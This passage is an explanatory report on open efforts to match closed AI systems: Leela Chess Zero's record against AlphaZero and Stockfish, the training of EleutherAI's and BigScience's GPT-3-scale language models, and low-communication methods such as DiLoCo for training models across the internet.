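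Some gaps in the published description turned out to be harmless. Shawul still found the account of AlphaZero's policy head ambiguous after the *Science* paper, so he trained small networks with his reading of it and with Leela's version, and saw little difference. But nobody can tell beforehand which omissions matter. For a team replicating an incomplete paper, pseudocode and exact settings are more useful than a longer description, and asking the original developers can save months. One of AlphaZero's developers, Matthew Lai of DeepMind, posting in a personal capacity as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, offered to clear up any confusion about the pseudocode and hoped that Leela would "catch up soon".

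### Was it as strong as AlphaZero?

AlphaZero never played Leela, so comparisons between them rely on shared opponents and tests. In January 2019 the TCEC organisers staged a match between Leela and Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had faced. According to *alpha zero simulation match in tcec*, Stockfish examined 875 positions for each one Leela examined, the same ratio as in DeepMind's match, but the openings and time limits differed, and Stockfish had more memory and a database of solved endgames.

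*Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?* (Mike, 2019) reports that Leela won 24 games, drew 71 and lost 5 in a 100-game match. It scored 59.5 per cent, compared with AlphaZero's 57.45 per cent over 1,000 games. With that many draws, the margin of error for 100 games is about five percentage points, so Leela could have been slightly weaker than AlphaZero or slightly stronger, though several people in the discussion concluded that it had overtaken AlphaZero. The choice of openings also affects such scores. Lai pointed out that if every opening heavily favours one side, even a much stronger program will score close to 50 per cent.

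Chess.com repeated the exercise in August 2020 over 200 games, using the openings AlphaZero had played and hardware meant to match the original balance (the_real_greco, *AlphaZero Match Will Be Replicated In Computer Chess Champs*). Leela won again, according to *TCEC S19 DivP Started; CCC15 in Brackets* (Chess for All Ages, 2020). By then its network had 30 blocks of 384 channels and needed more than three times as much computation per position as AlphaZero's, so the match tested a larger successor to AlphaZero. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) also write in *On the Road to Perfection?* that Leela overtook AlphaZero in 2020, but their source is the Leela project's own website.

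In 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* compared the project's networks with DeepMind's, without any search. DeepMind had published puzzle scores for AlphaZero's network and for a newer one with 270 million parameters. The volunteers tested their own networks on 1,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, rated between 2,200 and 2,800. The network evaluated the position after each legal move, and the test picked the move that left the opponent worst off. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right, though any checkmate was acceptable. AlphaZero's network scored about the same as Leela's Test30 network, and the newest Leela networks scored well above both of DeepMind's.

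This comparison is imperfect too, because the project tested its own networks, chose the puzzles and took DeepMind's scores from a published chart. Puzzles also reward finding a single best line, which is only part of playing well, and a test without search is a poor measure of a program that normally searches. Still, the match of January 2019 and the puzzles both indicate that Test30 was about as strong as AlphaZero. Leela went on to beat much newer versions of Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had played, so it very probably passed the published AlphaZero during 2019 or 2020. Outsiders can't assess any stronger version that DeepMind may have kept private.

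### Transformers trained on stored games

Leela moved away from AlphaZero's method in stages. Its developers added an output that predicts how many moves remain and another that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They also began training some networks on stored games from earlier self-play runs. Haque and colleagues report that by 2021 these networks were stronger than the ones trained directly in the self-play loop, and the project used them in tournaments.

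In 2022 the project switched to transformers. AlphaZero's network uses 3 × 3 filters, each of which combines a square with its immediate neighbours, so information takes several layers to cross the board. A transformer treats the 64 squares as 64 tokens and can combine information from any of them within a single layer. This suits chess, where a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner. The developers also added a module called smolgen, which uses the whole position to adjust how much each square draws on every other. They estimated that it made a network play as well as one 50 per cent larger, while slowing it by only 10 per cent.

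The first transformer, BT1, was about as strong as the best of the older networks, T78. The fourth, BT4, was nearly 300 Elo stronger at choosing moves without search, with fewer parameters and less computation, according to the project's account quoted in *Lc0 Blog Post* (Matovic, 2024). Much of such a gain probably disappears when the network is used with search. Another forum user noted that Leela was only fifth in a Chess.com event at the time.

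By late 2024 most of Leela's networks learned from stored games, which let the developers try dozens of designs without generating new games for each. The games came from self-play, so the networks still didn't learn from human play. But AlphaZero showed that one network could improve from random moves by learning from its own games, and training a transformer on another network's games doesn't test that. Leela had become an independent research project, far larger than the original. By June 2025 it had played more than 2.5 billion training games, over 50 times AlphaZero's 44 million.

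### NNUE and Leela's data in Stockfish

In the thread that announced Leela, Shawul predicted that if Stockfish ever changed its approach, it would keep its search and replace only its evaluation with a neural network. Stockfish made that change in the summer of 2020, using an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE).

Stockfish's search depends on speed. In DeepMind's first match it examined about 70 million positions a second against AlphaZero's 80,000, so a network of AlphaZero's size would have slowed it severely. An NNUE has only a few layers, and its inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of those inputs, so the program can keep the first layer's totals from the previous position, subtract the contribution of the piece's old square and add that of its new one. Only the small remaining layers need a full calculation, which an ordinary processor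 can do quickly.

Early tests were close. Chess for All Ages' *Alliestein Wins TCEC Cup 6; CCC Tests 'Stockfish NNUE'* (2020) reports three 200-game matches from that summer, in which Leela beat the NNUE version of Stockfish by one game and the old version by five, while the NNUE version beat the old one by one. Later that year the NNUE version beat Leela 54.5 to 45.5 in the TCEC final. But NNUE can't fully explain Stockfish's return to the top, because Stockfish had already won the previous final 53.5 to 46.5 without it.

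Leela's training data then helped to improve Stockfish. The Leela project publishes this data under an open database licence, and *The importance of open data* (Leela Chess Zero, 2021) records that on 14 June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on it. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish's small network learned to reproduce these evaluations, so Stockfish could use some of what Leela's large, slow network had learned and still run fast. Linscott also helped to start the project that built the new training software.

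The Stockfish announcement calls the freedom to combine the two datasets "essential for the progress made". Against the previous release, Stockfish 14 won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. It also had a larger, redesigned network, and the announcement doesn't separate the network's effect from that of Leela's data.

Stockfish has won every TCEC final between the two since 2020:

| TCEC season | Leela's wins | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Score, Leela–Stockfish |
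|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (2020) | 16 | 23 | 61 | 46.5–53.5 |
| 19 (2020) | 9 | 18 | 73 | 45.5–54.5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | 8 | 14 | 78 | 47–53 |
| 21 (2021) | 7 | 19 | 74 | 44–56 |
| 23 (2022) | 10 | 27 | 63 | 41.5–58.5 |
| 24 (2023) | 16 | 20 | 64 | 48–52 |
| 25 (2023) | 23 | 27 | 50 | 48–52 |
| 26 (2024) | 17 | 31 | 52 | 43–57 |
| 27 (2025) | 18 | 35 | 47 | 41.5–58.5 |

The margins depend partly on the openings. In season 20, the organisers put the most lopsided openings last. Each engine had won five games after 70, and Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 to Leela's three, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recounts in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish was better at both converting an advantage and defending a bad position. However, Leela beat Stockfish 8.5 to 7.5 in 2023 in the TCEC Cup, a shorter knockout event.

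Leela finished second again in season 28 (2025), but in 2026 it came third in the top division and missed the final. In Chess.com's championship that year, it finished fifth in the rapid event and ninth in bullet, the fastest format.

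## How EleutherAI and BigScience built open models to rival GPT-3

Volunteers' home PCs could generate self-play games for the Go and chess programs, but language models aren't trained on such games, and one of GPT-3's size doesn't fit on a single chip. At two bytes each, its 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, while the largest GPUs that EleutherAI and BigScience used had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training an open GPT-3 required hundreds of such GPUs in one building, software to split the model across them, and several hundred billion tokens of text.

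EleutherAI had none of this when it started in July 2020, but it could use some Google TPUs because one founder, Connor Leahy, still had access to them from an earlier project to copy GPT-2. EleutherAI admits in a history it published on its first anniversary that the founders hadn't expected to get very far.

### The Pile

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia, but it hadn't released the collection. Most groups without access to it relied on Common Crawl, the public web archive. EleutherAI's members were appalled by typical text from Common Crawl and decided to build a more varied dataset. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings in support: models generalise better when their training text is more diverse, and large models can pick up a new subject from a fairly small amount of text.

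The Pile contains 825 GiB (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 datasets, 14 of them new. Much of the work was tedious. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the group through a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data.

| Type of text | Main sources | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, legal and patent writing | PubMed Central, arXiv, US court opinions, US patents | 36.9% |
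| Web pages | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit | 28.1% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 15.0% |
| Code and technical questions | GitHub, Stack Exchange | 12.7% |
| Dialogue and other text | Film subtitles, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, mathematics problems | 5.8% |
| Encyclopaedia | English Wikipedia | 1.5% |

These shares include repeated text because EleutherAI gave better sources extra weight, as OpenAI had when it trained GPT-3. One pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, PubMed Central twice and the Common Crawl portion once. With the repeats, a pass covers 1,254 GiB. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces about 0.293 tokens per byte of the Pile, so a pass is about 395 billion tokens.

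Common Crawl supplies plain text, but EleutherAI instead extracted text from the original HTML with a tool called jusText, which gave cleaner results. For the other web pages, it copied OpenAI's method for GPT-2, which treats upvotes on Reddit as a sign that a linked page is worth reading. The book collection Books3 came from a copy of a private file-sharing site's library and later led to copyright disputes.

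Gao and colleagues used bits per byte to measure how well models predicted the Pile, because perplexity depends on how a tokenizer splits text. A perplexity of 8 means 3 bits of uncertainty per token. At 0.293 tokens per byte, that is 0.88 bits per byte, which can be compared across models with longer or shorter tokens.

They then trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile predicted every component of the Pile better than the other two did. This is unsurprising for court opinions or patents, which were rare in the other models' training data. The Pile model also did better on separate language tests, which is better evidence for the Pile's mixture of sources.

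GPT-3 struggled with many of the Pile's components, including academic writing. But some kinds of text are harder to predict for any model, so a high error doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacked practice with them. To separate the two causes, Gao and colleagues used OpenWebText2, the Reddit-linked pages, as a baseline and calculated for each component

Δ = (L_GPT-3, component − L_GPT-3, baseline) − (L_Pile, component − L_Pile, baseline)

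L is the prediction error, and "Pile" stands for the small model trained on the Pile. If a component is inherently difficult, both brackets are large and Δ stays near zero. If Δ is high, GPT-3 does worse on that component than expected from its general ability, and training on more text of that kind would probably help.

Other teams found faults in the Pile when they used it. Zhang and colleagues used only some of its components to train OPT, partly because others made training less stable in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised later users to remove the duplicates.

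### GPT-Neo and the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models

To use its TPUs, EleutherAI had to write its training code with Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library for splitting a model across many chips. Its members hated the library and its documentation. They used it to train GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, named for their parameter counts in billions, on the Pile. They regarded both models as trial runs and left them in storage for several months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The strong public interest surprised them.

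It was hard to compare open models fairly with GPT-3 because OpenAI sold access to four versions, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci, without publishing their sizes. Gao and colleagues first assumed that these had 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. By 2022 EleutherAI had concluded from their test scores that the sizes were closer to 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion, and Black and colleagues used these figures. The revision made the open models look less impressive, because Ada, Babbage and Curie were all smaller than first assumed. It also left GPT-Neo 2.7B with no OpenAI model of its own size on the API.

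GPT-Neo 1.3B has a counterpart in Babbage. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the design study for BLOOM, compared the two on 27 English tasks where guessing would score 33.3 per cent. GPT-Neo averaged 42.9 per cent and Babbage 45.3. BigScience then trained its own model of the same size on the Pile, using different software, and it averaged 43.5. EleutherAI's trouble with Mesh TensorFlow therefore explains little of the gap. The study attributes the rest to GPT-3's training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

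The most useful scores for GPT-Neo 2.7B come from HumanEval, a benchmark that tests the short programs a model writes by running them. GPT-Neo 2.7B solved 6.4 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 4.8 per cent for the smaller version.

### GPT-J-6B

In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised EleutherAI enough GPUs for a model of GPT-3's size, and the group began writing new software, GPT-NeoX, to use them. A worldwide GPU shortage delayed the GPUs. In the meantime, Ben Wang and others used the spare TPUs to run a simpler program, Mesh Transformer JAX, designed for models of up to about 20 billion parameters. They trained GPT-J-6B on the Pile and released it in June 2021.

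Wang's announcement described GPT-J as similar to Curie, and the scores that Black and colleagues later published support this. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. The average covers 15 language tasks and excludes a pronoun test with only about a hundred questions, where scores vary widely.

| Test | GPT-J (6B) | Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | DaVinci (175B) |
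|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Average of 15 language tasks | 45.6 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 51.7 |

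GPT-J is slightly smaller than Curie and scores slightly lower on average. It scores much higher on addition, probably because of the mathematics in the Pile. Black and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of better reasoning, since other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on sums whose numbers appeared most often in its training text.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI eventually got 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, in 12 servers of eight. The weights of a 20-billion-parameter model would fill one of these GPUs, and training requires storing several more numbers for every weight. The team therefore divided the model in two ways. It used tensor parallelism to split the arithmetic within each layer between two GPUs. It also used pipeline parallelism to assign different layers to four groups of GPUs, with text passing from one group to the next.

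Each copy of the model used eight GPUs (two times four), which filled one server, so the GPUs that exchanged the most data were in the same machine. The 12 servers held 12 copies. Each copy processed different text, and after every step the copies combined their results so that all had the same weights again. This method, called data parallelism, required a fast network between the servers.

The run took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens in total, which is more than one pass over the Pile. The error on held-out text kept falling as the second pass began, so the team let training continue. The run lasted 1,830 hours, about 76 days, and EleutherAI released the model in February 2022.

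The team lacked the resources to test different settings at full size, so it chose the learning rate by interpolating between those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of 13 and 175 billion parameters. It also discovered, too late to restart training, that a coding mistake made each layer normalise its input in two separate operations instead of the one shared operation the design called for. Small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

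OpenAI's API had no GPT-3 model with about 20 billion parameters. The nearest were Curie, with 6.7 billion, and DaVinci, with 175 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B's average score on 15 tasks was about 33 per cent of the way from Curie's to DaVinci's, and its size was also about 33 per cent of the way between theirs on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, EleutherAI's model performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of the same size would have. The closest open rival was Meta's FairSeq 13B, which GPT-NeoX-20B beat on 22 of 32 evaluations and lost to on four. The team could not explain the model's worst result, which was on HellaSwag.

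### Why EleutherAI never trained the 175-billion-parameter model

A simple formula shows the scale of the problem. Training compute, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, uses the same factor of 6 and ignores the attention operation, which usually adds less than 10 per cent.

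Multiplying 6 by GPT-NeoX-20B's 20 billion parameters and 472 billion training tokens gives an estimated 5.7 × 10²² floating-point operations of training compute. The GPT-J row below is based on the assumption that the model was trained for about one pass over the Pile.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Share of GPT-3's | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | about 400 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 5% | 67 |
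| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% | 24 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 123% | 2.1 |

Based on GPT-NeoX-20B's total compute and training time, each GPU performed about 90 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the same 96 GPUs would have needed about 420 days to train GPT-3, which is nine times larger, and longer if it ran less efficiently.

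A lack of hardware, not software, kept EleutherAI from training a model of GPT-3's size. By July 2021, it reported that its code could handle 175 billion parameters but that it was still working with CoreWeave to find the hardware. It eventually used 96 GPUs, which were enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model in two and a half months. After Meta published OPT in May 2022, there was much less reason to spend over a year on another English model of GPT-3's size.

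### ROOTS and the choice of languages

BigScience's grant on the French supercomputer Jean Zay gave it the machines that EleutherAI lacked. Collecting text was harder, because BigScience wanted a model for many languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting 1.6-terabyte collection, which combines 498 datasets in 46 natural and 13 programming languages.

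The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers. On the advice of language communities, they widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. The final list therefore depended on who took part, and it includes Basque and Chitumbuka but not German, Russian or Japanese. For the programming languages, BigScience followed DeepMind's selection for its AlphaCode system.

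Participants identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons, and picked out hundreds of websites for extraction from Common Crawl. These didn't yield enough text for a model of the planned size, so BigScience took the remaining 38 per cent of the corpus from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language to remove spam and machine-generated text without judging the content or grammar of what people had written. BigScience also removed near-duplicates and deleted the personal details it could find in OSCAR, such as social security numbers.

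The amount of text in ROOTS varies widely between languages. English makes up 30 per cent of it by size, Chinese 16, French 13, and Spanish and code 11 each. The Niger-Congo languages together have about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03 per cent, and one of them, Chitumbuka, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel.

### 117 days on Jean Zay

The computing grant limited the size of BigScience's model. It provided 384 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs for 18 weeks, or about 1.16 million GPU-hours. The design study by Le Scao and colleagues assumed 100 trillion useful operations per second per GPU and kept a margin for breakdowns, which left about 23 per cent more compute than GPT-3 had used. The scaling rules of the time favoured a model with up to 392 billion parameters, trained on only 165 billion tokens of text. BigScience chose to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the smaller languages would get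 enough training. With that much text, the compute budget allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters. The team benchmarked 20 designs in that range and picked one with 70 layers because it ran fastest among the suitable ones.

BLOOM used the same three kinds of parallelism as GPT-NeoX-20B, across 48 servers. It also used ZeRO, which divided the optimiser's records (the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight) among the GPUs to avoid storing duplicates. Each step processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 4.2 million tokens. Training on 366 billion tokens would take about 106 days at the 105 seconds per step measured in the benchmark. The actual run used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or about 117 days on 384 GPUs. That is 99 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, almost exactly what the planners had assumed.

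The run was smooth because BigScience had learned from an earlier failure. It had tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 GPUs, but the training broke down and could not be recovered. The team suspected float16, a 16-bit number format that overflows when values get too large. The new run used bfloat16, which the A100s supported and which covers a far wider range of values with less precision, and the problem disappeared.

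According to the BLOOM paper by Le Scao and colleagues, one or two GPUs failed each week during training. BigScience had four spare servers and saved the model every three hours, so these failures slowed training little. A software deadlock and full disks stopped training for five to ten hours at a time. The training error jumped only once and soon fell back.

Meta had much more trouble training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The training error also diverged repeatedly, and engineers had to return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. OPT kept its weights in float16, which may partly explain the divergence.

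### BLOOM's results

BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3 on HELM, a benchmark that tested many models on English tasks with five worked examples each. It did worse than OPT and newer systems such as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

BigScience's own comparison with OPT on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, looks more favourable to BLOOM. BLOOM was generally behind with no examples in the prompt, but with one example it led on four tasks and matched OPT on the rest. This is weak evidence because both models scored close to chance on most of these tasks, and one of the four that BLOOM won has only 56 questions in its validation set.

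BLOOM did better in other languages. It beat OPT at summarising articles in a test of nine languages, as expected given that OPT was trained almost entirely on English. BigScience also compared BLOOM's translations with those of M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation. The scores below measure overlap with a human translation, and BLOOM's prompt included one example translation.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
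|---|---|---|
| French to English | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| Hindi to English | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| English to Vietnamese | 28.5 | 35.1 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |

BLOOM translated into English better than out of it, and its Yoruba was close to useless even though Yoruba was in its training data, ROOTS. It could translate from Galician, which isn't in ROOTS, presumably because Galician resembles Portuguese. So having plenty of text in a closely related language could matter more than including the language itself. These tests don't include GPT-3, so they can't show how far BLOOM surpassed it outside English.

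### Why was BLOOM's English weaker?

The design study can be used to test the possible causes, because BigScience had trained small models that differed in one respect at a time. All had 1.3 billion parameters, and their scores are averages over the same 27 English tasks.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Did it apply to BLOOM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only → 13 languages | 41.7 | 38.6 | Yes, with 46 languages |
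| The Pile → English OSCAR | 42.8 | 41.7 | Partly, with a later version of OSCAR |
| Extra normalisation after the first layer | 43.5 | 42.2 | Yes |
| Learned position signals → ALiBi | 41.7 | 43.7 | Yes |
| 112 billion → 300 billion tokens | 42.8 | 43.5 | BLOOM used 366 billion |

Training on many languages lowered the score the most, by 3.2 points, when the English-only model was only 8.4 points above chance. If tokens were divided in proportion to file size, BLOOM trained on about 110 billion tokens of English, while OPT's schedule covered 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less English from that of sharing one network among many languages. The drop may be smaller at full size, since BigScience found that larger models handled many languages better.

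The quality of the English text probably mattered too. BigScience trained a 13-billion-parameter model on OSCAR alone, and it scored 47.1, while Curie, a model about half its size, scored 49.3, though OSCAR supplied less than two fifths of ROOTS.

Design choices are a less convincing explanation. The extra normalisation lowered performance by 1.2 points, and BigScience kept it only to prevent another breakdown, a precaution that bfloat16 may have made unnecessary. ALiBi, which represents the distance between words by weakening the links between distant ones, raised performance by 2 points. If the effects add up, which nobody tested, BLOOM's design was slightly better for English than GPT-3's. The tokenizer isn't the cause either, since it split English words into as many pieces on average as GPT-2's did.

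Too few training tokens per parameter held back all the models of this size, but that can't explain why BLOOM trailed OPT, because BLOOM had slightly more tokens per parameter. While BLOOM was training, DeepMind published new scaling rules that favoured smaller models and more text. For BLOOM's compute budget, that meant about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, but it couldn't have followed the rules in full because ROOTS had only 341 billion tokens.

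### Equal size, unequal performance

GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM have almost the same number of parameters, but their abilities differ depending on the text they were trained on. OPT was much better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.81 against 0.67 in one test where the prompt included examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data helped, though safety controls on OpenAI's API may have lowered GPT-3's score.

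BLOOM solved 15.5 per cent of HumanEval's programming problems at the first attempt, and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 15.4 per cent with a ninth of the parameters and about a seventh of the compute. When each model had 100 attempts, BLOOM solved 55 per cent and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 41 per cent. But a model with only 2.5 billion parameters from OpenAI's Codex family, which was trained further on code, solved 21.4 per cent at the first attempt.

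BigScience also trained BLOOM further, without changing its size, on 83 datasets of tasks phrased as instructions, and called the result BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ did far better on several multilingual tests where BLOOM had scored near chance. Most of the gain came within 6 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the original run. However, the model's first-attempt score on HumanEval fell to 12.1 per cent, probably because the new tasks included little code writing.

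Developers soon stopped treating parameter count as the main target. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same training compute for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, although Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and trained on four times as many tokens. Later open-weight models trained on far more tokens per parameter. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than five times GPT-3's compute for a model less than a twentieth of its size.

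## Training language models on computers scattered across the internet

EleutherAI and BigScience kept their GPUs in one building because the copies of a model must exchange updates at every training step. Leela Zero's way of dividing the work doesn't suit language model training, because self-play games need no such exchange.

Since 2020, several groups have tried to cut this traffic enough for ordinary internet connections to handle. Their largest completed run appears to be Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model announced in March 2026, which used about one and a half times GPT-3's compute. The large runs all tested whether scattered machines could train a useful language model, and none aimed to copy a particular closed model.

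### The cost of one exchange

A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending an update of that size over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. A server with eight H100 GPUs can compute a training step for the model in about 23 seconds, so it would spend more than 98 per cent of its time waiting if it sent an update after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with an exchange at every step would take 5,000 years.

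The exchange time per training step, in seconds, is

t = 8 × N × b / (B × H)

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes sent for each one, B the connection speed in bits per second and H the number of steps between exchanges. Sending one byte per parameter once every 100 steps brings the 1,600 seconds down to 8, and the server would then be computing about three quarters of the time. But coarser numbers and rarer exchanges both change the training itself, so the saving is only worthwhile if the model still learns well.

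### Hivemind and Petals

Hivemind is an open-source library that averages updates between computers over the public internet. In 2021, volunteers used it to train a model on consumer hardware in 22 days. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a standard server with eight V100 GPUs would have needed over three months, so the volunteers' computers together were as fast as a little more than four such servers. The organisers admitted only approved participants and assumed that their calculations were correct. Every machine held all the weights, so the model had to fit on a volunteer's computer.

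BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers run models that are too large for any one of them. Each volunteer loads some of the layers, and a user's text passes through a chain of volunteers that together hold the whole model. Generating text this way needs little bandwidth. A model of about 70 billion parameters typically represents a token as 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 kilobytes and cross a 100-megabit connection in just over a millisecond. Petals generates up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is fast enough for a chatbot. It can also fine-tune existing models, but it doesn't train them from scratch.

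### DiLoCo

The method behind most of the later runs came from Google DeepMind, the company whose Go and chess programs the first volunteers had copied. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, a worker is a machine or a group of machines in one place. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe rounds of four steps:

1. All k workers start round t with the same weights, θ(t−1).
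2. Each worker i trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps and ends with its own weights, θᵢ(t).
3. The workers average their total changes: Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)).
4. An outer optimiser uses Δ(t) to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Simply subtracting Δ(t), which would make the new weights the average of the workers' weights, performed poorly.

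The main DiLoCo experiment started with a model of 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. The model then trained for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500.

| Method | Exchanges | Relative time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, ordinary training | Every step | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | Every 500 steps | 1 | 15.02 |
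| One worker, eight times as many steps | None | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat ordinary training on the same amount of text with a 500th of the communication between computers. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because the team searched for good outer-optimiser settings and left the rest of the training recipe unchanged. The team's largest model had only 400 million parameters.

Increasing the number of DiLoCo workers beyond eight barely helped. Perplexity fell only from 15.02 with eight workers to 14.96 with 64, although 64 workers processed eight times as much text. Epoch AI cites later work in which going from one worker to eight reduced performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolated to 10,000 workers, the loss would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of six. DiLoCo therefore suits a few well-equipped sites much better than many home PCs.

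### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens in October and November 2024. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank 30 providers of computing power, including companies such as Hugging Face and individuals known only by online handles. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, worked at once on three continents.

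The servers exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. To shrink each number to 8 bits, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 buckets and sent only the bucket's number. It added the updates at full precision to limit rounding errors. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread across the world. Even with the worldwide servers, the GPUs were computing 83 per cent of the time. The system coped with servers joining and leaving one at a time, but when four of 12 dropped out together, the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

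On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9. INTELLECT-1 trailed both on HellaSwag. Its training text differed from Meta's, so these scores can't isolate the effect of DiLoCo, but they rule out DiLoCo having severely damaged the model.

Nous Research's Psyche network trained a larger model, Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Its training method, DeMo, exchanges data at every step but sends the largest changes first and holds back the small ones until they add up. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkpoint from Consilience's first run, after 1.2 trillion tokens. It did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using nearly five times the compute, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The testers had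 a competing model and described Consilience as unfinished. Consilience and INTELLECT-1 were also trained on different data, so the result is weak evidence against DeMo.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained its model on 1.1 trillion tokens through Templar, its section of the Bittensor blockchain network. Participants needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs. They trained separately for 30 steps at a time (about 20 minutes), then exchanged updates using SparseLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that compresses the updates more heavily.

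SparseLoCo divides a participant's changes, Δ, into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to give its position. A chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold saving. What a participant doesn't send goes into an error record, e, for later rounds:

sent = round(largest 64 of (0.95e + Δ))

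new e = 0.95e + Δ − sent

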